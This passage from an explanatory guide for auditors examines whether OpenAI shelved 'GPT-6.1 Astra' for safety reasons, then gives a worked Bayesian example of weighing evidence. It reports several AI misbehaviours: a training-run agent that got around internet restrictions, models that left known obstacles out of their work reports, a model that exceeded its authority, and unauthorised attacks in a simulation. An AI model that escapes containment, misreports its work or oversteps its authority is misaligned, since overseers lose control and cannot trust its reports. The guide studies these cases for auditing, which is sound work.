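The timing somewhat supports OpenAI's account, because a company is less likely to invent a safety problem when the delay harms its business. OpenAI gave up a more capable model the day before its annual developer conference, and *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* (Asianet Newsable) reports that OpenAI's rival Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 on the day the news broke. But the harm may have been modest. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. Asianet Newsable adds that the company planned to keep the underlying model and train it further.

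The pause is the hardest alternative explanation to separate from the stated reason, because it also concerned safety. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training, evaluating and running its most capable models with tools. Mint reports that the agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra, but if the pause covered that model too, staff may have been unable to finish testing it in time for October. OpenAI would then have delayed the release partly because of its own weak containment, not only because of how the model behaved. If Jain's account is right, OpenAI would be expected to hold back another model that regresses in the same way, but if the pause was the main cause, it might release such a model as soon as the pause ended.

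OpenAI's next release offers a partial test. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, having recently resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model and its sister, GPT-6.2 Sol, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception".

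Jain gave dishonest reporting as one of two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI then released a successor that was also worse than GPT-6 Astra at one kind of honest reporting. This is evidence against the idea that OpenAI holds back every model that regresses in this area, but it does not show that Jain's reason was a pretext. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been far more deceptive than its successor, or OpenAI may have cared more about GPT-6.1 Astra's habit of exceeding its authority. Jain also said that safety decisions involve trade-offs, which suggests that no single score settles them.

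To choose between these explanations, an auditor should ask for the scores of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tests. If the shelved model did much worse than the one OpenAI released in November, the stated reason is more credible. If it did about as well, managers would have to explain what else had changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides a public baseline. It has sections on obeying restrictions and on deceiving users, and it includes evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator.

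The auditor should also compare the shelved model with older ones. OpenAI had said that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, so the shelved model could be worse than GPT-6 Astra at this and still better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether a model "regressed" also depends on the test. Mint reports that the UK institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's claim.

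The auditor cannot tell from test scores alone when managers made up their minds. If staff had been preparing to show GPT-6.1 Astra at the developer conference, she could find out when they removed it from the programme and compare that date with the test results. She could also look for the first message in which a researcher raised a concern, and see who answered it.

Some of the people the auditor needs to interview may be reluctant to talk. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that they denied mishandling sensitive information and wrote in an open letter that the company's statements had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI said they had committed a serious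 breach of trust and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns, a position also covered in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Whoever is right, employees who have watched this happen will want to know what they may tell an outsider. The auditor should get the company's written permission for staff to speak to her, and show it to each of them before the interview.

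### Putting numbers on the evidence

An auditor can use probabilities to check whether she is giving a piece of evidence too much weight. The numbers in this example are invented. A company says that it delayed a model because of safety. The auditor takes this to mean that safety was at least one of the reasons the managers acted on, and before looking at the evidence she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that this is true.

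She then finds a memo, written early in the process, in which an engineer warns about the model's risks. She estimates a 0.6 probability of finding such a memo if safety caused the delay, and 0.15 if it did not. Because she started at 50 per cent, the new probability is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.15) = 0.8

or 80 per cent. The table gives the result for the same memo under a different assumption, and for an executive's assurance that safety was the reason. Each row starts again from 50 per cent.

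| Evidence | Probability of finding it if safety caused the delay | Probability if it did not | Updated probability that safety caused the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early risk memo | 0.60 | 0.15 | 80% |
| The same memo, if staff wrote such memos for auditors | 0.60 | 0.45 | 57% |
| Executive's assurance | 0.95 | 0.85 | 53% |

The memo is much weaker evidence if staff routinely write warnings because they expect an auditor to look for them, since she would then often find such a memo even when safety had not caused the delay. The executive's assurance raises her probability that safety was the reason by only three percentage points, because nearly any executive would give it. She would learn more if the executive declined to give it, which would lower the probability to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.15), or 25 per cent.

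The auditor should also be careful with the estimate of 0.15 for the original memo, because it covers every reason for the delay other than safety. Suppose she initially gave a chip shortage a probability of 40 per cent and a wish to impress regulators 10 per cent. A company short of chips might have only a 0.05 chance of producing such a memo, while one trying to impress regulators might have a 0.55 chance. Weighted by her initial probabilities, these average 0.15. After she finds the memo, the probability of the chip shortage falls to about 5 per cent, but that of the wish to impress regulators rises to about 15. She should now look for evidence that distinguishes a safety motive from a regulatory one, for example by finding out whether a lawyer had asked the engineer to write the memo.

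The auditor can multiply the odds from the memo and the executive's assurance only if, whether or not safety caused the delay, the memo had no effect on what the executive said. The memo favours safety by 0.6 to 0.15, or 4 to 1, and the assurance by 0.95 to 0.85, or about 1.12 to 1, so multiplying gives odds of about 4.5 to 1, or 82 per cent. But if the executive read the memo the night before her interview, it probably affected what she said. The auditor should then estimate how likely she was to give the assurance after reading the memo, first supposing that safety caused the delay and then supposing that it did not. If the answer is 0.95 in both cases, the assurance adds nothing and the probability stays at 80 per cent.

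The error is small here because the assurance was weak evidence, but it can be much larger with documents. Suppose two colleagues copied the engineer's warning into their own reports without checking it. An auditor who treated all three documents as independent would multiply 4 by 4 by 4, reach odds of 64 to 1, and conclude that safety was more than 98 per cent likely to have caused the delay. The copies add no evidence to the engineer's warning, so the right answer would still be 80 per cent. To avoid this error, she needs to find out who had read what before writing or speaking, which she can often learn from email headers and document histories.

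The auditor has to make the estimates that go into the calculation. She can improve them by checking how often the company's engineers wrote similar memos about models it released on time. She should write her estimates down before she reads the evidence, and repeat the calculation with less favourable ones. If her conclusion holds only if nobody was writing for auditors, she should find out whether anyone was before she reports it.
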